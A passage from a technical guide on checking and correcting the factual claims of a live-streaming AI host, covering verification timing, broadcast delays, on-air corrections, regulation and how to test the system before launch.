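where L is the length of the search, n the number of words in the question, t the word at which the search settles on its result, and r the number of words per second. Take a 12-word question at three words a second and a search of 0.6 seconds. If the search settles at the ninth word, one second of the question remains and hides all of it. If it settles at the eleventh, only 0.33 seconds are left. In "who makes the console called the PlayStation", the key word comes last, so an early search gains nothing.

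With those settings, at least 80% of the search could be hidden for 73.9% of the questions. The share was 95.2% among the questions, about a fifth of the total, for which the search found a page known to contain the answer. It was 68.1% among the rest, but for these "settled" means only that the top result had stopped changing, and that result may have been the wrong page.

In a simulated system, starting the search early delayed the answer to only one question in 60 in each group. One of these was a 17-word comparison whose search settled only at the thirteenth word. The early search fetched the wrong pages, and repeating it added about half a second. Whether a question was a simple lookup or a comparison explained only 5% to 6% of the variation in when searches settled. The position of the first name in the question may predict this better, though Galbraith hasn't tested that yet.

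Both studies present the technique as suitable for typed questions too. In principle it should work even better, because people type slowly. At 40 words a minute, the last three words of a question take 4.5 seconds to type, long enough to finish the 3.9-second search that Huang and colleagues reported. But Twitch and YouTube send a message only when the viewer presses Enter, so a host on those sites doesn't receive half-written questions. The technique works only in a chat box that the operator controls, and viewers may not expect software to read text they haven't sent.

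PredGen drafts an answer before the viewer finishes the question, then uses a model to check whether the draft is consistent with the part heard so far. A draft can pass this check and still be wrong for the full question. For example, the answer to "Is this cream safe?" can change when the viewer adds "for a baby".

On a public stream, the better time to run checks is while messages wait in the queue. A three-sentence answer lasts about 14 seconds, so a message that arrives at a random moment during it waits seven seconds on average before the host is free. The software can search, draft and check a reply in that time. Some of this work goes to waste, especially on a host like Ottilie that answers the newest message first, and it takes processor time from the current answer. With an index as small as Ottilie's, the time saved comes from drafting and checking early rather than from searching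 early.

### Running checks together and escalating the doubtful ones

Checks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. If a small verifier needs 0.1 seconds, a date comparison 0.01 seconds and a language model 1.5 seconds, running them together takes 1.5 seconds. The claims in a sentence can also be checked at the same time, so four claims that need 1.5 seconds each take 1.5 seconds in total instead of six.

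Even when checks run simultaneously, the sentence has to wait for the slowest one. If each call to a model has a 5% chance of running late, there is a 19% chance that at least one of four calls will (1 − 0.95⁴). Response time also varies widely between models. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that verify citations, the median call took 1.06 seconds with the fastest model and 7.44 seconds with the slowest of those that answered directly. It took 19.09 seconds with a model that reasoned step by step before answering.

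Escalation works like the word-level trigger described earlier, with a fast checker passing only the doubtful cases to a slow model. *CT0* (2026), which applies this to cybersecurity, gives the average time as

fast check + (share escalated × slow check)

Suppose a fast check takes 0.1 seconds, a slow one takes 3 seconds, and 30% of sentences need the slow check after the fast one. The average is one second per sentence, but 70% of sentences take 0.1 seconds and 30% take 3.1. A builder who plans around the average will have a gap before nearly a third of opening sentences, so the time budget has to cover the slow case.

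Sending less text to the slow model also saves time. In one CT0 task, the system escalated about half of its findings but took only a fifth as long as a full rewrite, because it regenerated only the uncertain fields. A live host can send the slow judge one doubtful claim and its passage instead of the whole draft.

Escalating claims from a fast verifier to a slower model may improve accuracy only modestly. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a fast verifier that escalated 29.9% of claims to a leading language model. The verifier let through 23.2% of unsupported claims on its own and 19.2% with escalation, at 61 times the cost. One statistical test supported this improvement and another fell just short, while the change in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. A likely reason for the modest gain is that the verifier never escalates false claims it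 approves with confidence.

A stricter rule reduces this risk. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), the small model can settle a claim only by marking it as supported with more than 99% confidence. Every other claim goes to a large model, so the small one can never reject a sound claim by itself. The large model must then check more claims, which is easier to fit in for the second and third sentences of an answer than for the first.

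### What happens when a check runs late

Every check needs a time limit. Ottilie originally had no limit on the model's replies, so one stalled reply could have silenced the host indefinitely. Chen added a limit of 45 seconds, and when the processor later ran out of memory during a broadcast, the host missed one message and carried on. That limit protects against crashes, but a limit on checking has to be much shorter and depends on the sentence's position. The first sentence must pass its check before the delay budget runs out, and each later one must pass before the host finishes the sentence before it.

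A loop that checks, rewrites and checks again also needs a limit on rounds. *StepWrite* (2025), a writing assistant that people use by voice, repeats the cycle up to ten times by default. In testing, the loop added no more than seven seconds to short drafts. A live host could allow one rewrite and cut the sentence if it still fails.

When time runs out, the software must either speak the unchecked sentence or withhold it. Speaking it keeps the show moving, but then sentences go out unchecked whenever the system is busy, and pranksters could keep it busy by flooding the chat. For small talk, the fast check is probably enough. The software should withhold a high-stakes claim until it passes the slow check.

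If a check runs late and the host hasn't read the question aloud, the host can skip the question. If it has read the question aloud, it needs a recorded line such as "I can't confirm that right now, so please check the product page." The line should not make a new claim such as "There's no sale at the moment," which could be false. The host should say "I'll come back to that" only if the software puts the question back in the queue.

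If the check on a later sentence runs late, the host can stop after the part it has confirmed, as long as that part doesn't depend on the unconfirmed sentence. It should say what is missing, as in "I can't confirm the price." Otherwise, a viewer who asked two questions may not realise that the host answered only one.

The operator can set the limits from measured times. If a host answers 460 questions a day and each needs one slow check, a limit that 95% of slow checks meet would still produce 23 timeouts a day. These timeouts should be logged separately from rejected drafts, because fixing them requires a faster checker rather than a better index.

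### One answer under two delay budgets

A viewer asks the shop's host, "Is this cream good for dry skin, and is it still on sale this week?" The model drafts three sentences of 12 words each:

1. "Yes, this cream suits dry skin, and it suits normal skin too."
2. "It costs twenty dollars until the end of the ninth of March."
3. "The sale covers one jar per customer, while the shop has stock."

The third sentence qualifies the second, so the host must not say the second until both have passed their checks. The schedules below assume 0.1 seconds for the search, 0.6 for writing each sentence, 0.1 for a small verifier, 1.5 for a language model as judge and 0.2 for the voice. Times in the schedules are in seconds from when the software picks the message.

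| Step | 2-second budget | 10-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Search the index | 0.0–0.1 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Write the first sentence | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Write the second and third | 0.7–1.9 | 0.7–1.9 |
| Small verifier | 0.7–0.8, first sentence only | 1.9–2.0, whole draft |
| Judge | 1.9–3.4, second and third | 1.9–3.4, whole draft |
| Read the question aloud | No time | 4.0–10.0 |
| Confirm the price with a new search | No time | 3.4–9.4 |
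| Speak the first sentence | 1.0–5.8 | 10.0–14.8 |
| Speak the second sentence | 5.8–10.6 | 14.8–19.6 |
| Speak the third sentence | 10.6–15.4 | 19.6–24.4 |

Under the 2-second budget, only the small verifier checks the first sentence. Searching, writing and synthesis leave 1.1 seconds for that check, and even the fastest model in HALLMARK, with a median of 1.06 seconds, would miss that limit nearly half the time. The judge therefore checks the other two sentences while the host speaks the first. Its deadline is 5.6 seconds, which leaves 2.2 seconds to spare. If the judge is late, the host says that it can't confirm the price and stops there.

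This schedule is safer because the claim that is easiest to check comes first. A statement about skin types comes straight from the product record and rarely changes. If the model had opened with the price, the riskiest claim would have had the weakest check. A builder with little time for checks can instruct the model to begin with the most stable fact.

Under the 10-second budget, the host continues its narration for four seconds. The judge receives the complete answer by 3.4 seconds, so the host can still skip the question without anyone noticing. Once the draft passes, the host reads the question aloud while a slower check confirms the price from a second source, such as the shop's till system. The table allows six seconds for this. Because the price comes in the second sentence, the check could run until 14.6 seconds without causing a gap.

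On slower equipment, writing the answer uses up the time an audience will wait. Ottilie's Twitch machine takes more than eight seconds to produce a first sentence. If the host then read this 15-word question aloud, its answer would begin about 15 seconds after the message, but the checker could work during the six seconds of reading.

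## Supervising the broadcast and correcting a spoken error

Checks before speech let some errors through. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 20 of the 830 answers the audience heard were false, and a stale index added more. An editor can still catch a few such errors in the last seconds before they air. The operator has to correct the rest afterward.

### The stop button

A broadcast delay is a buffer that holds the finished sound and picture for a fixed time, typically five to ten seconds, before releasing them to the audience. Radio and television stations use one to catch swearing on live programmes. An editor hears the programme as it enters the buffer and can press a stop button, which discards the buffered seconds and plays something safe instead. The station then has to refill the empty buffer before the button can work again. A live AI host can refill it by playing a few seconds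 of stored narration. The host's software also records where each sentence begins and ends, so it can delete one sentence and keep the others.

The editor has less time to act than the full length of the delay. In the three-sentence answer about the face cream, under the 2-second budget and with a 7-second delay, the first sentence enters the buffer between 1.0 and 5.8 seconds after the software picks the question. The audience starts to hear it at 8.0 seconds, so an editor who is listening has 2.2 seconds after the sentence ends to decide and press the button. That is enough time to stop a slur, or a wrong price if the editor knows the right one by heart, but not to look up a death toll.

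Reading gives the editor more time than listening, because the text is ready before the audio. At four words a second, an editor who starts when the first sentence is written finishes it at 3.7 seconds and has 4.3 seconds left. The third sentence doesn't reach the audience until 17.6 seconds, nearly eight seconds after the editor has read the whole answer. The screen should show each sentence beside its source passage and highlight the names, dates and figures, because a person can compare two dates in four seconds but can't weigh an argument in that time.

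The delay adds its full length to the wait for every reply. Ottilie's viewers on Twitch already wait about 10 seconds, so a 7-second delay would make them wait 17, and another 17 if they ask a follow-up question. Phone callers can avoid the extra wait if they hear the host directly while the broadcast is delayed, but then they hear the answer before the editor has judged it.

With a stop button, an error can air if the editor looks away, because the answer goes out unless someone acts. With an approval button, the host stays silent until someone presses it. The operator can use a stop button for ordinary answers and an approval button for high-stakes claims such as voting deadlines. If no editor is on duty, the software can restrict the host to pre-approved answers.

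Staffing is the larger cost. AI Anno answered about 460 questions a day. At 14 seconds an answer, that is less than two hours of speech, but the answers were spread over 24 hours, so someone would have had to watch the whole time. Supervisors may also stop paying attention during a long shift with few errors. Software that alerts them when a draft contains a high-stakes claim would help, though it won't recognise every such claim.

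### A second system that keeps checking

Some designs send the first answer before checking it and have another program correct it. *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) describes GradSchool.chat, a text chatbot that helped prospective graduate students think about research careers and answered questions about particular professors. The team found it hard to filter messages while the model was still writing them, so they added a second assistant that reviews each message and posts a correction if the message conflicts with information the professor supplied.

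In one example, the first assistant suggested that a student contact Professor Jen Golbeck. The second called the advice "mostly accurate" but added that Golbeck asks students to read her website before contacting her, and that she wasn't directly hiring students the university had not already admitted. Park and colleagues found that the second assistant improved factual safety and helped users understand what each assistant was for.

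The second assistant covered only a narrow set of facts, such as recruitment and contact policies. During the trial in November 2023, one of the eight professors withdrew after the chatbot gave a wrong email address, a wrong lab acronym and wrong information about the admissions committee. A narrow corrector still suits a live host, because an operator can list the facts that matter most (prices, deadlines, eligibility) and keep a verified record of each. But a GradSchool.chat user sees the error and the correction together on the screen, while a listener may leave after hearing the error and miss the second voice's correction.

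A corrector for open-ended subjects has to find its own evidence. *LiveFC* (Venktesh and Setty, 2025) presents one built for political debates. The system transcribes the audio, identifies each speaker and picks out claims worth checking. A language model turns each claim into questions, and the system searches the web, scholarly articles and a collection of 280,000 earlier fact-checks. An entailment model then compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the system adopts the majority verdict.

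In a test on the first US presidential debate of 2024, the system found all 30 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact examined. Its verdicts matched PolitiFact's with an F1 of 87%, or 84% if true and false claims count equally. The only delay reported is "within seconds", which is too vague for planning a correction.

The system gave verdicts on 691 claims and disputed 375 of them, so the 30 claims compared with PolitiFact are about 4% of its output. Venktesh and Setty acknowledge that some of the extra claims were false positives or too minor to matter, and they removed these afterwards. On claims from Factiverse, the company where Setty works, the verdict model's F1 was only 71%. The debate may have been easier because politicians repeat claims that journalists have already written about. The system is two years old, and a version with current models would probably do better.

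A live AI host can be checked with a simpler system, since the operator already has the text and knows who is speaking. Transcribing the audio is still useful for catching misread numbers. The corrector should also be able to return "not enough information". LiveFC's verdict model had to choose between "supported" and "refuted", and on air that forced choice could make the host retract a true statement.

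False alarms are a bigger problem after an answer has been spoken, because the first checker has already removed most of the false answers. With the same error rates as that checker, the corrector would rightly dispute 16 of the 830 spoken answers and wrongly dispute 81. These figures are optimistic, since the errors that passed the first checker are probably harder to detect. A corrector that spoke without human approval would spread more falsehoods than it removed. The corrector should instead alert an editor, who compares the claim with the evidence and decides whether to correct it.

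### Warning viewers on the screen

An operator could instead show the alarms to the audience and let viewers judge. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a browser extension. The extension sends each finished reply from ChatGPT or Claude to another company's model, which looks for problems such as invented facts and overconfidence. A coloured label then appears under the reply, and clicking on it opens an explanation.

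Forty-five frequent chatbot users used the extension for two weeks. It hid its warnings in the first week and showed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that it had made them more aware of possible harms, and their average rating of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5.

Their behaviour changed much less. In the first week, users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the replies that the extension had flagged without telling them. With visible warnings, they did so after 10.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant across participants. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell. The study had no comparison group, so even these changes may have had other causes.

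Some users also assumed that an answer without a warning had been approved. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged." This assumption is risky with a live host, because its outdated answers would often go unflagged.

The extension flagged about 44% of replies in the second week, mostly for minor concerns. Users rated 67% of the visible warnings helpful, but viewers would soon learn to ignore warnings if a stream put them on nearly half of its answers. Viewers also can't reread a spoken sentence when a label appears seconds later. A specific caption, such as "Price not confirmed, see product page", takes less effort to follow than a general warning and shows viewers what to do.

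A permanent on-screen line that identifies the host as an AI and gives an address for corrections will appear in every clip that viewers cut from the stream, unless they crop it out.

### How much a correction repairs

People can go on relying on a false statement after they have heard and understood the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. To measure it, researchers must compare people who heard both the falsehood and the correction with people who never heard the falsehood. To measure how much the correction helped, they compare people who heard both with people who heard only the falsehood. A correction can help a lot without removing all of the falsehood's influence.

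Estimates of how much misinformation still affects people after a correction vary widely. A meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants found a small remaining effect, a correlation of −0.05, which was only just statistically significant. In many laboratory experiments, though, stating that an earlier report was wrong has only halved the number of times people refer to it. Blank, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, and a co-author pooled 25 studies of eyewitness memory and found that warning participants after the misinformation cut its effect to less than half, on average.

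False claims about science may be harder to correct, though researchers disagree. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Chan and Albarracín combined 205 results from studies with 60,861 participants and concluded that attempts to debunk false scientific claims were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). They put the average effect in the original analysis at 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26, and argue that the null result does not show that corrections fail. In a published reply (2025), Chan and Albarracín defend their conclusion and their decision to combine several kinds of correction study.

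The interval includes both no effect and a modest benefit, so it doesn't justify giving up on corrections, but a one-sentence correction may not be enough to undo a shopping host's false health claim. None of these studies tested a live host, and a wrong sale date is probably easier to correct than a belief about vaccines, because few people are attached to a sale date.

The 32-study analysis also found that corrections worked better when they gave a coherent account, when they fitted the audience's existing views, and when they came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well after a delay, after several repetitions of the falsehood, or when the audience had heard it from a credible source. An operator can act on most of this by having the host correct itself, in the same voice, before it repeats the error. A separate correcting voice, like GradSchool.chat's, makes it clearer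 who is checking whom, but loses the advantage of having speakers retract their own statements.

Wording matters because a correction that repeats the falsehood can make it more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar statements. Suppose the host said that the cream's sale lasted until the end of March. A good correction would be:

"I need to correct a date. The twenty-dollar price ends on the ninth of March. I gave a later date a minute ago because I had an old price list."

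This correction begins and ends its main sentence with the right fact, identifies the error without repeating the wrong date, and explains how it happened. The explanation has to be true, so the host should leave it out until an editor has found the cause. "Earlier information may have been inaccurate" would be useless because viewers couldn't tell which information was being corrected.

### Viewers who have left

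Speed matters for another reason, which is that the audience changes. Suppose that half of the people who heard an error leave every ten minutes, and that a correction removes half of the error's influence on those who hear it. If *s* is the share of the original audience still present, the influence that remains across all of them is

1 − 0.5*s*

| Correction comes after | Original audience still present | Influence remaining |
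|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 53% |
| 5 minutes | 71% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 13% | 94% |

Both assumptions are guesses, and an operator can replace the first with the channel's own statistics. On these numbers, a careful on-air correction after half an hour achieves almost nothing, so the operator has to correct the error by other means.

Viewers who left before the correction are hard to reach. The operator can reply by name to the viewer who asked the question, who is most likely to act on the answer. A notice in the chat or on the channel's page will reach some of the others if they return. Clips are even harder to correct, because a 20-second clip of the error leaves out a correction that came a minute later. The operator can usually remove clips from its own channel but not copies posted elsewhere. It can also publish a short clip of the correction, which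 at least gives people something to post in reply.

### From the alarm to the amended index

The operator should decide before the first broadcast who can order a correction. On a campaign's or shop's stream, the people in charge are often those with the most to lose from admitting an error, so the editor on duty needs authority to correct a factual mistake without asking the candidate or the sales manager. If the host runs unattended, someone has to be on call, and the software should stop the host from discussing the disputed subject until that person responds.

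A workable timetable for a significant error would be:

| Time after the alarm | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Software or editor | Cut the sentence if the host is still speaking, and block further answers on the subject |
| Within a minute | Editor | Check the claim against a source outside the index, and approve the wording |
| At the next sentence break | Host | Speak the correction, with a matching caption and a pinned chat message |
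| During the next hour | Host | Repeat the right fact, since viewers come and go |
| The same day | Editor | Amend the index, stored answers, recording and clips |

If a minute isn't enough to establish the truth, the host can say, "I can't confirm the sale date I gave, so please check the product page before you buy." A trivial error, such as a mispronounced name, needs only a note in the chat. Interrupting the show should depend on whether somebody could lose money, miss a deadline, come to harm or suffer damage to their reputation.

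Broadcasters already have rules for correcting spoken errors. The New York public radio station WNYC corrects significant errors in its audio in the next newscast when possible, or on a later day at a similar time, when many of the same listeners may be tuned in. For written articles, it corrects the text and attaches a statement about the error. The operator of a live host with a regular weekly stream can also make corrections at a similar time.

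The operator should correct the recording just as openly. Silently cutting the false sentence would keep new viewers from hearing it, but people who remember the original would not learn that it was wrong. The operator can instead mute or overlay the sentence, add a caption at that point and list the correction in the video's description. It should also keep an unedited copy, the draft and the source passages the draft was based on, in case someone complains.

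A spoken correction leaves the source document unchanged. If the error came from an outdated passage, the host will repeat it as soon as the subject is reopened, so the editor has to replace the passage and withdraw any stored answer that relied on it. The editor should also search the log for earlier answers based on the same passage, because the viewers who received them need a correction too. If one passage affects 1% of AI Anno's 460 answers a day, the host has given four or five wrong answers a day since the passage went out of date.

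### The *Washington Post*'s podcasts

In December 2025, the *Washington Post* launched "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into a spoken briefing for each user, read by synthetic hosts. The briefing isn't live, but it raised the question of whether a publisher can hold AI speech to a lower standard than its own articles.

*Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours, staff had found misattributed and invented quotations, and cases where the podcast presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. The newspaper's head of standards called the errors "frustrating for all of us."

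The company had known about the problem. In *‘Iterate through’* (2025), Tani reported that between 68% and 84% of scripts had failed in three rounds of internal testing. The review concluded that further small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much, but the product team recommended releasing the podcast with a label saying it was a work in progress and could contain errors.

Those percentages are the share of scripts that testers judged unpublishable, not the share that contained falsehoods. The company had told testers to fail any script they were unsure about, and a script could also fail for its tone or a missing attribution. Even so, a newspaper would not publish articles with a warning if two-thirds of them had failed its review.

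A *Post* spokesperson defended the release as the normal way to develop a digital product and said the podcast was clearly labeled "Beta." Bailey Kattleman, the newspaper's head of product, told NPR that one language model writes each script and a second checks it for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). The app advises listeners to check what they hear against the original articles.

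The staff's union said that the newspaper corrects errors in its stories, and asked why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard". One journalist, quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Staffers Slam Error-Laden AI Podcast Launch*, rejected the argument that the podcast was a product and not journalism, saying that it was putting words in people's mouths and that reporters would face the consequences.

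The union has the stronger case on corrections. Listeners can learn from a beta label that errors are possible, but not which quotation was false. Advice to verify leaves the checking to people who presumably chose audio because they didn't want to read. Personalisation makes corrections harder because each listener hears a different script, so the newspaper can notify the right people only if it keeps every script and a record of who played it. A live host's errors are easier to correct because everyone hears the same broadcast and one correction can address them all.

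The *Post* kept the podcast. In the interview *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (Me, Myself, and AI, May 2026), the newspaper's chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, was still discussing its experiments with personalised AI podcasts.

### Who answers for the error

The UK has one of the clearest rules on spoken corrections. Rule 5.1 of the broadcasting regulator's code (Ofcom, 2019) requires news "in whatever form" to be duly accurate. Under rule 5.2, broadcasters should normally acknowledge and correct significant mistakes "on air quickly", and schedule corrections appropriately. Ofcom issued new guidance on this part of the code in March 2025. The code binds licensed broadcasters and the BBC, so it would cover an AI newsreader on a television channel but not a shop's Twitch stream.

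Three cases show how Ofcom applies the rule:

- After an inaccurate report on the BBC's evening news in February 2021, the BBC put a note on its website and the reporter posted a clarification on Twitter. Ofcom decided that a significant mistake on a matter of public interest needed a correction on air, as Press Gazette reported.
- Channel 5 News wrongly said in September 2018 that the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter had died of poisoning. It took more than a week to broadcast a correction, and Wilkins (2019) records that Ofcom found this too slow.
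- Channel 4 News breached the accuracy rule when it named someone after a terror attack, having skipped its own procedure for single-source allegations under time pressure. But Ofcom accepted its efforts to correct the mistake, according to HoldtheFrontPage.

A prompt correction therefore avoided a second breach, though it didn't excuse the original error. The BBC case is the most useful for a live host's operator, because a pinned comment is equivalent to that website note.

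The European Union's rules concern disclosure, so a host can comply with them and still give a wrong polling date. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. It has also required anyone who uses a system to create a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, which would probably cover a lifelike avatar of a real candidate.

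China's measures on live-stream e-commerce, which took effect on 1 February 2026, require sellers who use an AI-generated presenter to label it and to keep reminding viewers during the broadcast that it is artificial. The repeated reminders reach viewers who join after the start.

In the United States, liability for what an AI host says depends largely on who counts as the author of the words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argued that whether Section 230 protects an AI system depends on technical details, such as whether the system quotes its sources or writes new text. They opposed blanket immunity but also saw many obstacles to holding a company liable, including the difficulty of proving a state of mind. In one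 of their examples, an older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that a court had found Lemley himself liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

A live host that writes its own sentences is less clearly quoting someone else than one that reads out a passage, so its operator shouldn't assume that Section 230 covers what it says. Several companies may share the work, with one supplying the model, another the avatar and a third the products. Their contract should state which company monitors the broadcast, has the power to stop it and pays for the correction.

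## Testing the system and deciding whether it may go live

The procedure below tests the complete system, so that whoever is responsible for the host's errors can know how many to expect. Testing the language model alone isn't enough, because a host with a good model can still make errors if its index is neglected, its checker is overloaded or its voice misreads dates. An outsider, such as a standards editor, could run or audit the procedure.

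The operator first freezes the model version, instructions, index, checkers and hardware. It then writes down the results it will require for launch, so that nobody can relax the requirements after seeing the scores. Someone who didn't build the host writes at least half of the questions and keeps them secret until the test. The software logs every question, passage, draft, checker verdict and recording, with times, so an auditor can regrade a random sample and recompute the scores.

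### Writing the questions

A set of 600 questions for the shop that sells the face cream might look like this:

| Group | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 300 | "does this work on dry skin??" | Answer correctly |
| Facts that changed last week | 100 | "How much is it?", the day after a sale | Give the new price |
| False premises | 60 | "Why did you withdraw the cream?" | Correct the premise |
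| Questions the index can't answer | 80 | "Can I use it with my eczema medicine?" | Abstain |
| Hostile or coordinated chat | 60 | Twenty accounts say the cream burns skin | Don't repeat the claim |

The ordinary questions should come from real chat logs, spelling mistakes included. For facts that changed, the tester can compare this week's index with last week's and ask about every replaced passage. The tester should also look for changes missing from the index, since these will show whether it is stale.

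Questions that the index can't answer are harder to write, because a model may know the answer from training. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) solved this by giving models an index of the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, then asking about features that the wiki documented only later. A second model and a human reviewer checked that the old pages didn't contain the answers. The researchers also discarded any question with a word such as "new" or "recently", which would have hinted that the answer was missing. A shop can do the same by asking about a product that isn't yet on sale and leaving its record out of the test index.

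One of their questions was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the old wiki didn't mention the item. One model answered that it lacked the information, another gave a made-up figure of eight, and a third answered that no such item existed. Thakur and colleagues call the third error a premise denial and count it separately from abstention. A builder who trains a live host to reject false premises may also train it to deny true ones. If a viewer asks about a cream launched that morning, the host could wrongly answer that the shop doesn't sell it. To detect this problem, the test needs questions with true premises as well as questions with false ones.

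The study also found that changes meant to improve answers can make models abstain less. When models could request up to two more searches, correct abstentions fell significantly in 30 of 40 configurations, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. It also tests vague questions, which livestream viewers ask constantly, such as "Is it still available?" when three products are on screen.

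To test how the system handles hostile chat, the tester should replay a flood of messages from many accounts, not just single messages. The flood should include several wordings of each attack and requests for the host to perform a false claim as part of a script.

### Grading truth and groundedness separately

Two people grade each spoken answer claim by claim without knowing which configuration produced it, and a third settles disagreements. They listen to the recording instead of reading the draft. They check truth against current outside evidence, such as the shop's till system, and groundedness against the passages in the log. The two grades together point to the fault:

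| | Passages support the claim | Passages don't support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | Right by luck or from training |
| False | Fault in the index | Fault in the model, which the checker missed |

A chatbot's grades for groundedness and correctness can differ widely. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. Three people scored its answers from 0 to 2. On ten questions about postponement, the answers scored 2.00 for groundedness but only 1.37 for correctness, so a builder who measured only groundedness would have missed the errors.

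Correctness is also harder to grade than groundedness. Across the whole test, the three graders gave identical scores for groundedness on 90% of answers but for correctness on only 56%, often because they disagreed about whether an answer was partly or fully correct. Writing the correct answers in advance helps graders agree. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), where the questions had well-defined answers, three people agreed almost perfectly on 2,500 of them. The grading rules should also cover how to score the persona's invented details, which Chen's test of Ottilie left unclear.

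### Using a model as grader

Grading 600 answers by hand takes days, so builders often give the job to a language model. How well this works depends on what the model has to judge. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with people on 80% to 95% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) sorted citation errors into fixed categories and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its model grader scored between 0.79 and 0.88. But when *Healthier LLMs* (2026) had a model grade public health answers for factual consistency, the model's kappa with two human reviewers was only 0.06 and 0.17, while the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.46.

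Model graders also err in different directions. The grader in the exam study was more generous than people on correctness, while the one in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal answers, was stricter. It failed 15% of the answers that people accepted and passed 3% of those they rejected. Using two model graders gives little protection, since in experiments described in *Voice Agents* (2026), automated graders agreed with each other more than with people.

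Identifying abstentions also takes care. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model and a person disagreed on 16 of 100 responses, and in 10 of those the model labeled the response an abstention when the person didn't.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for these errors. If the grader passes a share *p* of all answers, passes a share q₁ of the correct ones and fails a share q₀ of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is

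(p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In their example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, so the grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the host is right 98% of the time, the grader passes 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 88.8% of its answers, and the host seems to be wrong 11.2% of the time instead of 2%. The formula recovers the 98%, but only if the tester knows q₁ and q₀. To estimate them, people have to grade some of the same answers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 such answers to narrow the uncertainty interval to less than ten percentage points. That is still far too wide for a launch decision that may depend on whether the error rate is 1% or 3%.

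Comparing systems with a model grader is even riskier, because the grader may judge one system's style more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on mathematics questions. Their true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but the grader's raw scores put the weaker one 4.6 points ahead. A model grader is useful for sorting answers so that people see the suspicious ones first, but people should still grade every answer that counts towards the launch decision.

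### What to measure, and under what load

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False answers on air | Share of spoken answers with at least one false claim |
| Sound answers withheld | Share of sound drafts that the host never speaks |
| Time to first audio | Median and 95th percentile, measured on a viewer's device |
| Audible gaps | Silences of more than a second within an answer, per hour |
| Time to correction | From the first false word the audience hears to the spoken correction |

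To count the withheld answers, people have to grade the drafts that the checker stopped as well as the ones it passed. To measure time to correction, the tester can plant a false price in a private broadcast and time how long the editor takes to correct it.

The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of answers arrive. In a run of 8,600 answers, 430 would take longer, and the median wouldn't show how long. *The Living Library* (2026) reports response times for a talking exhibit at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library. Over 457 answers, the median wait was 2.55 seconds and the longest was 7.14 seconds. Visitors pressed the talk button 653 times, and the other presses included interruptions, repeat requests and timeouts. A tester should keep timeouts in the results, because someone was waiting for an answer.

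Testers should measure response delay from the audience's end. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tested OpenAI's speech model GPT-Live over the phone. By the model's own timestamps, it began to answer after 0.8 seconds, but passing the audio through OpenAI's service added almost 1.4 seconds. Fillers can also make a system seem to answer faster than it does, so *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) records the time to any speech separately from the time to the factual answer.

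Accuracy and delay need to be tested together because improving one can worsen the other, especially under load, and a test at a quiet time would miss this. The checker from the earlier example cut the share of false answers on air from 10% to 2.4%. If 20% of its checks run late on a busy night and the host speaks the unchecked drafts, the false share rises to 4.2%. If the host withholds those drafts instead, the false share stays at 2.4%, but the share of sound answers withheld rises from 10% to 28%.

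The tester should replay recorded chat at perhaps twice the busiest expected rate, on the machine that will run the broadcast, with the voice and video running too. The replay should last several hours and include a restart. Qiu and colleagues' self-hosted model usually produced its first text in about a third of a second, but took 4.3 seconds on the first request after a cold start.

### How many test answers are enough

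A rate per claim sounds better than a rate per answer. With a 2% error rate per claim and five independent claims, the share of answers that contain an error is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Launch criteria should therefore use the rate per answer, which is what viewers experience.

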